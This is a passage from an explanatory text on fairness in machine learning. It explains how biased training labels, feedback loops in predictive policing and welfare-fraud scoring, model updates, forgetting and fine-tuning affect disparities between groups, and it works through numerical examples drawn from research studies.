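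If the reviewers had rejected 300 of the 500 suitable people in B at random, the records would show most of the 500 as rejected. A model that can tell the groups apart would then reject all 500 and do worse than the reviewers. An equal-opportunity constraint helps here, even though the firm can check it only against the records. A model that rejects everyone in B has a recorded true-positive rate of zero there, so it must also reject everyone in A to satisfy the constraint. It would then make 700 errors against the records, 500 in A and 200 on the people in B whom the reviewers accepted. A model that approves all the suitable people in both groups would make only 300, so training selects the right model.

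Blum and Stangl prove a general version of this result. It rests on these assumptions:

- The best possible classifier approves the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each, so the groups have equal shares of suitable people.
- The records of group A are right.
- Reviewers reject suitable people in B with a fixed probability ν, whatever their other features, and never accept unsuitable ones.
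- The model has unlimited data and can use or infer group membership.

Let *r* be B's share of the population, and η the probability that even the best classifier is wrong about someone. If no records are missing, the constrained model with the fewest errors against the records is the best classifier when

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The first term is the contribution of A's correct records and the second is the contribution of B's, which turns negative when the reviewers are harsh enough. In the example, *r* is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the sum is 0.4 and the method works. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the method works for any ν below 1, even when some of B's records are also missing. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to cases where η varies from person to person.

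The postcodes violate the third assumption. The model that copies the reviewers makes no errors when measured against the records, so its true-positive rate is already 100% in both groups and the constraint does not change it.

The copying model violates demographic parity, since it selects 50% of A and 30% of B. But demographic parity doesn't determine which decisions the firm should change. The firm could approve the 200 suitable people in B whom the reviewers rejected, approve 200 unsuitable people in B, or turn away 200 suitable people in A. Each choice equalises the selection rates and disagrees with the records exactly 200 times.

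#### Reweighting

Another approach is to change how much each record counts. When the reviewers randomly reject 300 of the 500 suitable people in B, B's records list 200 people as suitable and 800 as unsuitable. If each of the 200 counts four times, the two totals are equal, as they are in A. Among the truly suitable people in B, the weighted count is then 800 acceptances to 300 rejections, so the model approves them all.

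*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) gives conditions under which weighting the records corrects for biased labels. The true labels must satisfy a chosen fairness rule, such as demographic parity. Among all labels with the same amount of bias, the recorded labels must also be the closest to the true ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For demographic parity, the true odds of someone being suitable are then the recorded odds multiplied by a constant for that person's group. Training on suitably weighted records is therefore equivalent to training on true labels, though for a slightly different mix of applicants. The method finds the weights by repeatedly training a model, measuring the remaining disparity and adjusting the weights.

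Reweighting multiplies the recorded odds by a constant, so it fails in the distrusted postcodes, where no applicant was accepted and the odds are zero. It also fails in the case of the lost files, because the recorded rate of suitable people already looks right and so the method makes no adjustment. Blum and Stangl show that an equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the best classifier in the lost-files case.

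#### Mistakes in both directions

Equal opportunity can do harm when reviewers also accept unsuitable people. Suppose the labels in B are wrong 30% of the time in either direction. The records then list 500 people in B as suitable, but 150 of them are not. A model that judged everyone correctly would approve only 350 of those 500, so its recorded true-positive rate would be 70% in B and 100% in A. Equal opportunity requires the two rates to be equal, so this model would violate it.

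*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows how bad this can get. If the groups are otherwise identical and the model applies one rule to both, its recorded true-positive rate in B is 0.7 times its real true-positive rate plus 0.3 times its real false-positive rate. In A, where the labels are right, the recorded rate equals the real one. The recorded rates in A and B can be equal only if the model approves suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

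An experiment on census income data had a less extreme result in the same direction. Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of women's labels and left men's unchanged. Adding an equal-opportunity constraint narrowed the gap in true-positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, even though the men's labels were correct.

They also show that when a model satisfies equalized odds on the records, the gap between the groups' real true-positive rates equals the model's recorded true-positive rate minus its recorded false-positive rate, multiplied by the difference between the groups in how often reviewers reject suitable people. For the firm's original model this gives (100% − 0%) × (40% − 0%) = 40 points, the same gap as in the first table. The real gap therefore grows as the model gets better at separating the recorded labels.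 The derivation assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true label. This holds for a model that copies the records, but not for one that predicts correctly despite random mistakes in them, like the model that approved all 500 suitable people in B.

Which fairness rule survives therefore depends on the error. Liao and Naghizadeh analysed a firm that accepts everyone above a cutoff on a single score and checks its chosen rule against biased records. They asked whether the same rule would also hold in truth:

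| Error in the records | Equal selection rates | Equal true-positive rates | Equal false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unsuitable | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unsuitable people in the advantaged group recorded as suitable | Holds | Fails in general | Holds |
| Scores of suitable people in the disadvantaged group recorded too low | Fails | Fails | Holds |

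"Holds" here means only that the firm treats both groups equally by its chosen rule; its decisions can still be wrong. The error in the first row raises the cutoffs for both groups, so the firm turns away more people from each while still meeting the rule.

### Experiments with a known bias

Researchers can test these methods by adding a bias of known size to a dataset's training records and evaluating the results on unaltered records. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine fairness methods this way on one synthetic dataset and four standard ones, including credit and criminal-justice records. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's favourable or unfavourable records, in 100 combinations, and separately flipped up to 90% of its favourable labels.

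Many of the fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and an ordinary model without one was often fairer. Three methods stayed stable: a simple form of reweighting, Jiang and Nachum's version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and chooses among them at random. Sharma and colleagues added errors at random within each group and label, which suits reweighting and the constraint. The results are therefore encouraging for records with careless errors, but they don't show how well the methods handle errors made by reviewers who distrust certain postcodes.

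More recently, Ceccon and colleagues varied the proxies as well, using seven datasets, two of them medical images. They flipped some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, removed some or all of its records, and strengthened or weakened the proxies by adding or deleting features. Label bias combined with proxies did far more harm than under-representation in the training data, which was less harmful than the literature usually suggests. This fits the formula from the admissions study, in which label bias passes into the predictions to the extent that the features reveal the group.

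Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, studied how large an added bias must be before an auditor can find it. They trained models to predict rearrest within two years, using records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from a public dataset about the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. They resampled the training records of a chosen group to multiply its odds of rearrest by a factor Δ. For example, Δ = 2 raises a true probability of 30% to 46%, because the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7. A search algorithm then looked for the subgroup, defined by a combination of characteristics, whose risk the model most overstated compared with the unaltered outcomes.

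The researchers proved that, with enough data, this search will detect any Δ above 1, and they calculated the smallest detectable Δ for a limited sample. Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. The exception was a bias against white women in a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the separate effects of each feature. The model could not represent an effect specific to white women, so it spread smaller errors over all women and all white people, which made the bias harder to find. Even when Δ was large, the group that the search found overlapped only about 40% with the right one. Adding a term for white women to the model solved the problem.

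As a real example, the researchers used 760,489 stops that New York police made on suspicion of weapon possession between 2008 and 2012. They estimated each stop's chance of finding a weapon from its location and circumstances. Stops with at least a 10% chance were 4.8% of the total but produced 46% of the weapons. People who were neither Black nor Hispanic made up 23% of these stops, compared with 9% of all stops. The researchers used the high-chance stops as a benchmark and trained models on data that also contained low-chance ones. The search found the same affected group each time, however many low-chance stops they had added.

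Both tests gave the auditor better records to compare with. The researchers call the high-chance stops "less biased" rather than unbiased because they still reflect where the police chose to patrol. Rearrest also depends partly on policing. Newer methods try to find bias without a clean set of records for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies mistakes in outlines drawn on images such as photographs of skin. It reports that its audit can find label bias if the pattern of mistakes can still be distinguished from the real signal in the image. In the firm's records, nothing distinguishes a prejudice against certain postcodes from a good reason to reject people who live there.

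### Finding out how the records went wrong

Every recovery method above requires assumptions about whom the reviewers' mistakes affected, in which direction, and whether the mistakes depended on anything else in the file. The firm can't get these assumptions from its records.

The firm can get some evidence by giving a trial to some of the applicants it rejected. In simulations of lending, *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants and tracking whether they repaid was enough to show how far a lender's past decisions had distorted its data. The firm could give trial jobs to 70 of the 700 people it rejected in B. About 20 of them should turn out to be suitable if the reviewers were prejudiced, and none if the reviewers were right. If all 20 came from the same few postcodes, the firm would know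 that the mistakes were not random, so neither reweighting nor an equal-opportunity constraint could be relied on to find the other 180.

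## Updating a model on new records

The firm could also wait for records of new applicants. If the decisions about them are better than the old ones, a model that learns from those decisions might improve without anyone finding out what went wrong. Routine updating can use all the firm's records, old and new (cumulative updating), or only those that have arrived since the last update (latest-batch updating).

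People usually update a model because the world has changed. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals' patients changed so much that the model issued 43% more alerts, and its users had to disable it temporarily.

Newer decisions may also be fairer. Suppose the firm replaces the reviewers who distrusted certain postcodes, and the new ones judge everyone correctly. Each year, 200 qualified people in group B apply from those postcodes, and all are now accepted. A model trained only on the latest year learns to accept such people. A cumulative model is also trained on the old records. If those cover five years, they contain 1,000 rejections of qualified people from those postcodes, so the model makes the fewest errors by continuing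 to reject such people until the acceptances outnumber the rejections, after six years of new decisions.

All of this assumes that people make the new decisions. If the model does the screening and the firm files the model's rejections as "unsuitable", each year adds another 200 rejections to the records. Both kinds of updating then train the model to repeat its mistake.

### Patrols follow records, and records follow patrols

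When a model's predictions affect which new records are collected, updating the model on those records creates a feedback loop that can make an existing mistake worse. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied an example with one police officer and two districts in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with odds set by the number of incidents on record in each. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Recording that crime changes the odds for the next day, while nobody records anything in the district the officer didn't visit.

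The officer in this model has no prejudices and records every crime correctly. Even so, the share of visits that go to B tends to 100%. To see why, let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the incidents on record and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> the crime rates. The chance that the next logged incident comes from B is

*n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>).

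Whenever λ<sub>B</sub> is larger than λ<sub>A</sub>, B's expected share of new records is larger than its present share, so its share tends to rise toward 100%. The crime rate counts twice because it affects both the records that send the officer to B and what the officer finds there.

The runaway is easiest to follow in a department that makes 1,000 patrols a round and divides them according to the last round's incidents alone. These are the average results, starting from an even split:

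| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents logged in A | Incidents logged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 29.8 | 77.2 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 0.9 | 109.0 |

By round 50, the records show over a hundred times as much crime in B as in A, although the real difference is 10%.

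A department that keeps all its records reaches the same outcome, but much more slowly. Starting from equal counts, A's file would have to grow about a thousandfold before B got two-thirds of the patrols. The theorem describes the long run, which the department may never reach when the rates are this close. It matters more when the rates are further apart. If B had twice as much crime as A, and so two-thirds of the total, B would be getting 90% of the patrols by the time A's file had grown ninefold.

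If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the early records decide how patrols are split in the long run. If each district starts with one incident on file, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be any figure between 0% and 100%, so the officer never learns that their crime rates are equal.

#### Changing the update rule

Ensign and colleagues stop the runaway feedback by discarding some of the incidents that officers discover, with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the incident's district. Suppose A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100, and 10% of patrols in each district find a crime. Officers log 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the 10, which leaves 9 from each, so the records show equal crime. A less wasteful version keeps every incident but gives it less weight the more patrols its district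 had. Under that rule, the department in the table would reach 476 patrols in A and 524 in B by the second round and stay there.

Residents' own reports help too, because they don't depend on where the officer went. If the department gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the long-run share of patrols in A is

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ\*κ],

where λ\* is A's true share of the crime and κ is the two districts' combined rate of reports divided by the difference between their rates of discovery. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 21 and A gets 46.4% of the patrols, close to the 47.6% it should have. For rates of 10% and 20%, κ is 3 and A gets 26.8%, when it should have 33.3%. So reports prevent a complete runaway, but they leave the largest error where the districts really differ, which is also where a forecast would be most useful.

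Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on more realistic figures, using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and the next had 379. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7% of the patrols sent to the two. When the simulated department counted only incidents that its officers discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first district. With the correction, that district's share settled near 56.7%. They also filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime much as seismologists forecast aftershocks, without changing the program. Its forecasts then hovered around the right split, though they were still noisy.

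The correction removes the bias that comes from where officers are sent (selective labels), but not the bias in what they record once there (label bias). Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and officers record every offence in B but only half of those in A. The corrected rule will then send two-thirds of the patrols to B, and keep doing so. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime rates don't track true ones.

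Residents' reports have a similar weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues on simulated crime in Bogotá. Districts where victims were less likely to report crime got fewer predicted hotspots than they should have, whatever their actual crime rate.

A simulation of 300 days in Baltimore compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older practice that sends officers to the areas with the most past crime. Both had feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse in a longer run. When two of the methods learned from all the city's crime records for 2018 and 2019, the bias drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work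 on Oakland had found. A feedback loop amplifies whatever differences the records start with, so the direction of the bias in one city does not reliably predict its direction in another.

There is little field evidence. Semsar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. The trial did not track where patrols became concentrated after long use, so it doesn't test for a runaway feedback loop.

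### What a decision can change

Policing is an example of only one kind of loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by which part of the process a decision alters:

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | A college admits few people from one group, and fewer of them apply the next year |
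| Individual | What the person is really like | A news feed changes its reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower gets a loan, defaults and has a lower credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training records | A bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone records it | A bank charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

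When a police department uses a model to direct patrols and then updates it on the crime records those patrols produce, it creates a feedback loop. The loop arises because the department learns more about crime where its officers go, so its records depend on its own decisions. Reweighting the records works in this case because it corrects for that dependence.

Reweighting can't repair an outcome loop. If a bank charges people in group B a higher rate and more of them default as a result, the defaults are real and correctly recorded. The next model's training data will then contain good evidence that B is risky. The bank would need to find out how the same people would repay at the lower rate. Loops can also work in a group's favour. Someone with a poor credit score who gets a loan and repays it will have a better score next time.

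Several loops can run at once, which makes the long-term effect of a rule hard to predict. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated three systems under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about how people respond. In lending, the difference between Black and White approval rates grew by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by at least 10 points in about a sixth of the combinations. The choice of lending rule mattered most. Maximising profit produced less unfairness in the long run than equalising true-positive rates. This agrees with an earlier theoretical result by Liu and colleagues. A plausible mechanism is that a lender that approves more people from a group to close a gap also approves more who default, and their credit scores then fall.

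In the policing simulation, a measure of how unequally patrols fell across districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. A higher rate of discovering crime outside the predicted hotspots reduced this rise the most. In the third system, which scored patients for the risk of opioid misuse, the gap between men's and women's average scores rose from about 0.3% to 2.9%, and nearly all the variation depended on which of two model types the developer chose.

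She and her colleagues did not check the simulations against real systems, and they point out that testing a possibly harmful system on real people would be ethically questionable. They note that their policing results agree with those of Ensign and colleagues. That is fairly weak support, because both studies assume that police discover more crime where the model sends them. The simulations are more useful for showing a developer which choices to worry about than for predicting how large a gap will become.

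### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a system to detect incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. The system learned from its own cases and was in use for years. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* describes how the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

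The model scored claims for risk. Its designers had made nationality a risk factor, so people without Dutch nationality received higher scores from the start. The model also adjusted itself based on experience, without meaningful human oversight. Amnesty calls the result a "discriminatory loop", in which the system flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

Such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch nationals each submit 10,000 claims, and 200 in each group are wrong. Officials randomly pick 1,000 Dutch claims and 3,000 non-Dutch claims to review, and find 20 and 60 wrong ones. If the model's next version treats every unreviewed claim as correct, it will learn that non-Dutch nationals are three times as likely to submit a wrong claim. If it learns only from the reviewed claims, it will learn the same 2% rate for both groups.

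Learning only from reviewed claims would not help if officials judged one group more harshly. In the Dutch system, an official had to review each flagged claim by hand but received no explanation of the score. Unlike the DWP's caseworkers, an official who knows that a claim scored high but not why has some reason to assume that something is wrong with it, and may record that assumption as a finding.

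Officials caused the rest of the harm by suspending the benefits of people the system selected, investigating them with hostility, interpreting the rules rigidly and recovering money ruthlessly. Some families fell into debt or lost their homes. People whom the authorities had labelled fraudsters went years without answers about what they had done wrong. Amnesty also describes how the need to prove that the system was efficient gave the authorities a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. Spreading these accusations more evenly with a fairer score would not have made them true.

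In this case, the higher rate of flags for non-Dutch nationals also doesn't show how much self-learning added to the disparity, because nationality was a factor from the start. Measuring the effect of self-learning would require running the unchanged original version on the same claims.

### Updates measured on patients' records

Davis and colleagues compared frozen and updated models using the records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals for American veterans. They trained three models on the 2013 operations to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or catch pneumonia within 30 days. They kept one version of each model frozen, updated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from what happened to patients, and followed both through to 2023.

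The updates were small. They left the model's internal rules alone and recalibrated its scores, so that if patients with a score of 10% were in fact dying 8% of the time, the model would say 8%. Over the ten years, the mortality model needed two of these corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The results differed from model to model:

| Model and measure | Gap in the frozen model | Gap in the updated model |
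|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Returned to near its first size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Grew | Still grew, though accuracy improved for both |
| Pneumonia: fit of predicted to actual risk, women and men | Shrank | Stayed about the same, so ended wider than in the frozen model |

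In the last row, the frozen model's gap shrank only because its predictions for men had become worse. Updating repaired those predictions, since men had 91% of the operations and a correction fitted to all patients is mostly a correction for men. The larger gap after updating is therefore not evidence that updating made the model less fair. For this reason, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend reporting each group's own error rates alongside the gap. Updating also made the readmission model more accurate overall, but the model then identified a smaller share of the patients who did return to hospital than it had in 2013.

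A correction based only on a patient's original score can do little about group differences. A Black patient and a White patient who both scored 10% before the update will have the same score afterwards, even if their real risks differ. Updates that change how the model weighs a patient's features could have a larger effect on group differences, either reducing or increasing them.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested updates of that kind on data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a patient would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating. The first four rows of this table give the average gap between groups in the true-positive rate, in percentage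 points, and the last gives the AUC:

| | Never updated | Latest batch only | Random sample of past records | All past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| AUC | 59–62% | 60–61% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

In Bilionis and colleagues' averages, latest-batch updating had larger gaps than cumulative updating for age, education and income, but the smallest gap of any approach for sex. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that latest-batch updating consistently widened the gaps. The case against keeping a model frozen is at least as strong, since the frozen models had the largest gaps for sex and education.

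The random samples were about the same size as a batch, and they did nearly as well as the full records. The trouble with the latest batch is therefore probably that it comes from few patients, rather than that it has few records. Each patient belonged to only one batch, and with 99 to 181 people in a dataset, a batch held perhaps 15 to 30 of them, so a few unusual patients could skew the model. This is also a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points in the table.

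An update can change a model's prediction for a person even when nothing about the person has changed. Up to 7% of the predictions flipped between versions. Frequent flips affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and were somewhat more common among girls than boys. Comparing error rates would not reveal these flips, because one patient's flip can cancel out another's.

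In both studies, researchers updated the models retrospectively, using real patients' data. No doctor acted on the predictions, so neither study could contain a feedback loop. Evidence from updates in actual use may be slow to arrive. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of the AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were reported to have been retrained on new data.

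### Forgetting

Fine-tuning an existing model on only the latest batch of records can also make it lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training reduces errors on the new records, and nothing in the procedure protects the earlier learning. The loss may affect some groups more than others. If a bank's latest batch has 990 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, training can reduce the overall error by adjusting the model's weights to suit A, even if the model gets worse at judging B.

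Forgetting is most visible in class-incremental learning, where a model learns new categories in sequence, such as a few occupations at a time, and must still recognise the old ones. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) compares several methods on a dataset of biographies. One early method averaged 52% accuracy over the sequence but had fallen to 18% by the end. Another finished at 98% accuracy, but its final gap between groups was 0.095, compared with an average of 0.052 over the sequence. Every sequential method ended with a larger gap than its average. Forgetting may explain this, but so may the task becoming harder as categories are added.

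The same work proposes a method that keeps a small selection of old examples and trains on them again alongside the new ones. The final gap depended on which examples it kept. It was 0.061 with a random selection and 0.044 with a selection meant to represent the variety of the old data, about the same as when the method trained on everything at once (0.048). This reduced accuracy by three or four points. *CILIATE* (2023) also tries to make class-incremental learning fairer, by refining both the dataset and the training. These are laboratory tasks, and a bank that updates a loan model isn't usually adding categories, but the remedy is easy enough to apply there too. An organisation that can't retrain on everything can keep some old records and make sure that they include enough people from each group.

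Using only recent records can hide a disparity as well as create one. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications a month from group B and approves 2 percentage points fewer of them than it should. If its monthly monitoring ignores gaps below 5 points, it will never raise an alarm, but after two years the bank will have wrongly refused 480 people. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) therefore measures unfairness from the first decision onwards and adjusts the approval threshold to compensate for the accumulated gap. Equalising approval rates this way requires only a record of the bank's decisions. Equalising true-positive rates also requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank never finds out.

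## Fine-tuning a model on corrected data

Corrective fine-tuning, unlike routine updating, aims to reduce a disparity. It makes sense when most of the model is sound. The firm's model is wrong only about qualified applicants from the distrusted postcodes, so fine-tuning has only one pattern of error to correct.

Only some ways of preparing the data would help this firm. Like reweighting, balancing (including equal numbers from each group) would fail because the firm's records contain no accepted applicants from the distrusted postcodes. Relabelling works if new reviewers reassess some of the applications from those postcodes and mark the qualified ones "suitable", because the model's rule then no longer fits the data and further training will change it.

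### A loss with a fairness term

A developer can also change the objective. The number that training reduces, the loss, normally measures only how badly the predictions fit the labels. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, fine-tuned models that diagnose skin and lung conditions from images, using a loss with two parts:

loss = β × *L* + (1 − β) × *B*

*L* is the prediction error. For each image, it adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, multiplied by a weight. A confident wrong answer therefore adds much more than a hesitant one. The rarer label has the larger weight. If a tenth of the images are positive, each positive has a weight of 0.9 and each negative a weight of 0.1.

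*B* is the fairness term:

*B* = |*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>|

Here *a*<sub>1</sub> is the average logarithm of the model's scores for people in group A with a positive recorded label, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the same average for those with a negative one. The *b*s are the averages for group B. Suppose a hiring model gives applicants recorded as suitable a score of 0.82 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and gives those recorded as unsuitable 0.20 and 0.10. The logarithms are about −0.2, −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3, so *B* is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. *B* is a smooth substitute for equalized odds, which depends on counts of decisions. Those counts usually stay the same when a weight changes slightly, so they don't show which way to adjust the weight during training.

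Training mostly improves the predictions when β, a number between 0 and 1, is near 1, and mostly closes the gap when β is near 0. *B* would also fall if the model gave worse scores to the suitable people in group A, so the developer needs *L* to discourage that.

*L* and *B* both depend on the recorded labels, which the firm's model already reproduces, so both are close to zero. Fine-tuning on the old records with this loss would barely change the model. Once reviewers relabel some of the rejected applicants, the model's low scores for them increase *L* and lower *b*<sub>1</sub>, which increases *B*.

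### Which weights to change

The models in these studies are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. The earlier layers turn an image or text into features, and the last layer weighs those features to produce a score. A developer can fine-tune only the last layer, the whole network, or selected weights throughout it.

Yan and colleagues compared all three. They first trained a network on 45,489 images to tell melanoma from other skin lesions. They then fine-tuned it on about 3,600 further images, half of light skin and half of dark, and tested it on two other collections, Fitzpatrick-17k (16,577 images) and DDI (656 images). The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between light and dark skin, in percentage points:

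| Fine-tuning | AUC, Fitzpatrick-17k | Gap, Fitzpatrick-17k | AUC, DDI | Gap, DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 15.9 | 60.1% | 11.3 |
| Whole network, balanced data | 58.6% | 16.0 | 59.2% | 14.1 |
| Whole network, balanced data and fairness term | 58.7% | 12.3 | 58.0% | 12.8 |
| Last layer only | 57.1% | 11.3 | 59.0% | 8.8 |
| Selected weights (SWiFT) | 66.8% | 9.6 | 62.5% | 6.4 |

Balanced data alone did not help. Adding the fairness term narrowed the gap on one dataset but not the other. SWiFT did best on every measure, but its AUC of 66.8% is still poor for a diagnostic tool.

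SWiFT estimates how strongly each weight affects *B* and *L*, then lets a weight change more if it matters more for the gap than for the predictions. It first updates the earlier layers, with β near 0. Then it sets the last-layer weights that contribute most to the gap to zero and retrains the last layer with β near 1.

Choosing the right weights explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the estimates with random numbers, the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k still fell from 15.9 to 12.8 points, about half the full reduction.

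Training only the last layer takes little compute, but that layer can only reweigh the features the earlier layers produce. If those features mix signs of disease with signs of age, the last layer may not be able to separate them. In a test on chest X-rays, last-layer training slightly widened the gap between older and younger patients, from 5.1 to 5.6 points on one collection and from 7.8 to 8.1 on another. SWiFT reduced these gaps to 2.5 and 6.2.

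Yan and colleagues measured all these gaps against recorded diagnoses. If doctors miss melanoma more often on dark skin, a model that misses the same cases will look fairer than it is.

### Does the original model's bias survive?

Many developers start from a model that somebody else pre-trained on a large general collection of images or text. Researchers have disagreed about whether the model's biases survive fine-tuning for a new task.

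Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple model to show how they can. The model adds up weighted features and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. After each training example, each weight changes by

−η × (score − label) × feature,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose a hiring model gives a weight of −4 to living in a distrusted postcode. The feature is 1 for people who live there and 0 for everyone else. If the new data include nobody from those postcodes, every change to this weight is zero, and it will still be −4 however long training lasts.

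The new data might also include a qualified applicant from one of those postcodes, labelled "suitable" (1). If her qualifications add 2 to the total, the total is −2 and her score is 0.12. With η at 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 × (0.12 − 1) × 1, or about +0.09. Training on enough such applicants will remove the penalty. The new data therefore have to include examples that contradict the bias, because data that merely lack it may leave it in place.

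Salman and colleagues found much the same in image models. They put a small yellow square on some of the dogs in a large image collection, so that the pre-trained model associated the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the model for other tasks, using images without squares. Adding a square to a test image still made the model misclassify it, though less often when they had fine-tuned the whole network instead of only the last layer. When they spread squares evenly across the new categories, so that a square no longer predicted anything, fine-tuning the whole network removed the bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not remove it completely.

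The same thing happened with a more realistic bias. A model was trained on celebrity photographs with too many old men and young women, then fine-tuned on equal numbers of old and young women. It still tended to classify men as old, even when fine-tuning could change the whole network. When only the last layer could change, adding men to the new data, balanced by age, did not remove the bias.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They always trained the whole network, and their new data always included both men and women. In one experiment the task was to detect eye bags in 1,024 photographs, and only 20% of the photographs with eye bags showed women. The model wrongly saw eye bags on men far more often than on women. The researchers then raised the women's share, either by using different photographs or by reweighting the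 ones they had:

| Women's share of the photographs with eye bags | Gap in false positives, different photographs | AUC | Gap in false positives, reweighting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 88% | 45 points | 89% |
| 30% | 27 points | 88% | 34 points | 89% |
| 40% | 5 points | 85% | 17 points | 86% |

The test photographs kept the original 20% share throughout. So a developer who wants to cancel a bias may need to deliberately choose training data that differ from the cases the model will be used on.

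The choice of pre-trained model often made little difference to bias after fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky compared a model pre-trained to recognise gender with others pre-trained on less gendered tasks. After fine-tuning, the gender model was no more biased than the others on 7 of 11 facial attributes. On the other four, the choice of starting model stopped mattering once there were enough new photographs, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

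A small change in the data also helped with under-representation. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned to recognise household objects using 128 photographs, mostly from richer regions, and tested on photographs from a wider range of homes. Doubling the share of training photographs from such homes, from 10% to 20%, raised accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A model pre-trained on more varied photographs reached only 13.1% with the share still at 10%.

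Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the content of the new data also mattered: the yellow square's effect survived even whole-network training when the new images contained no squares.

#### Text is harder to rebalance

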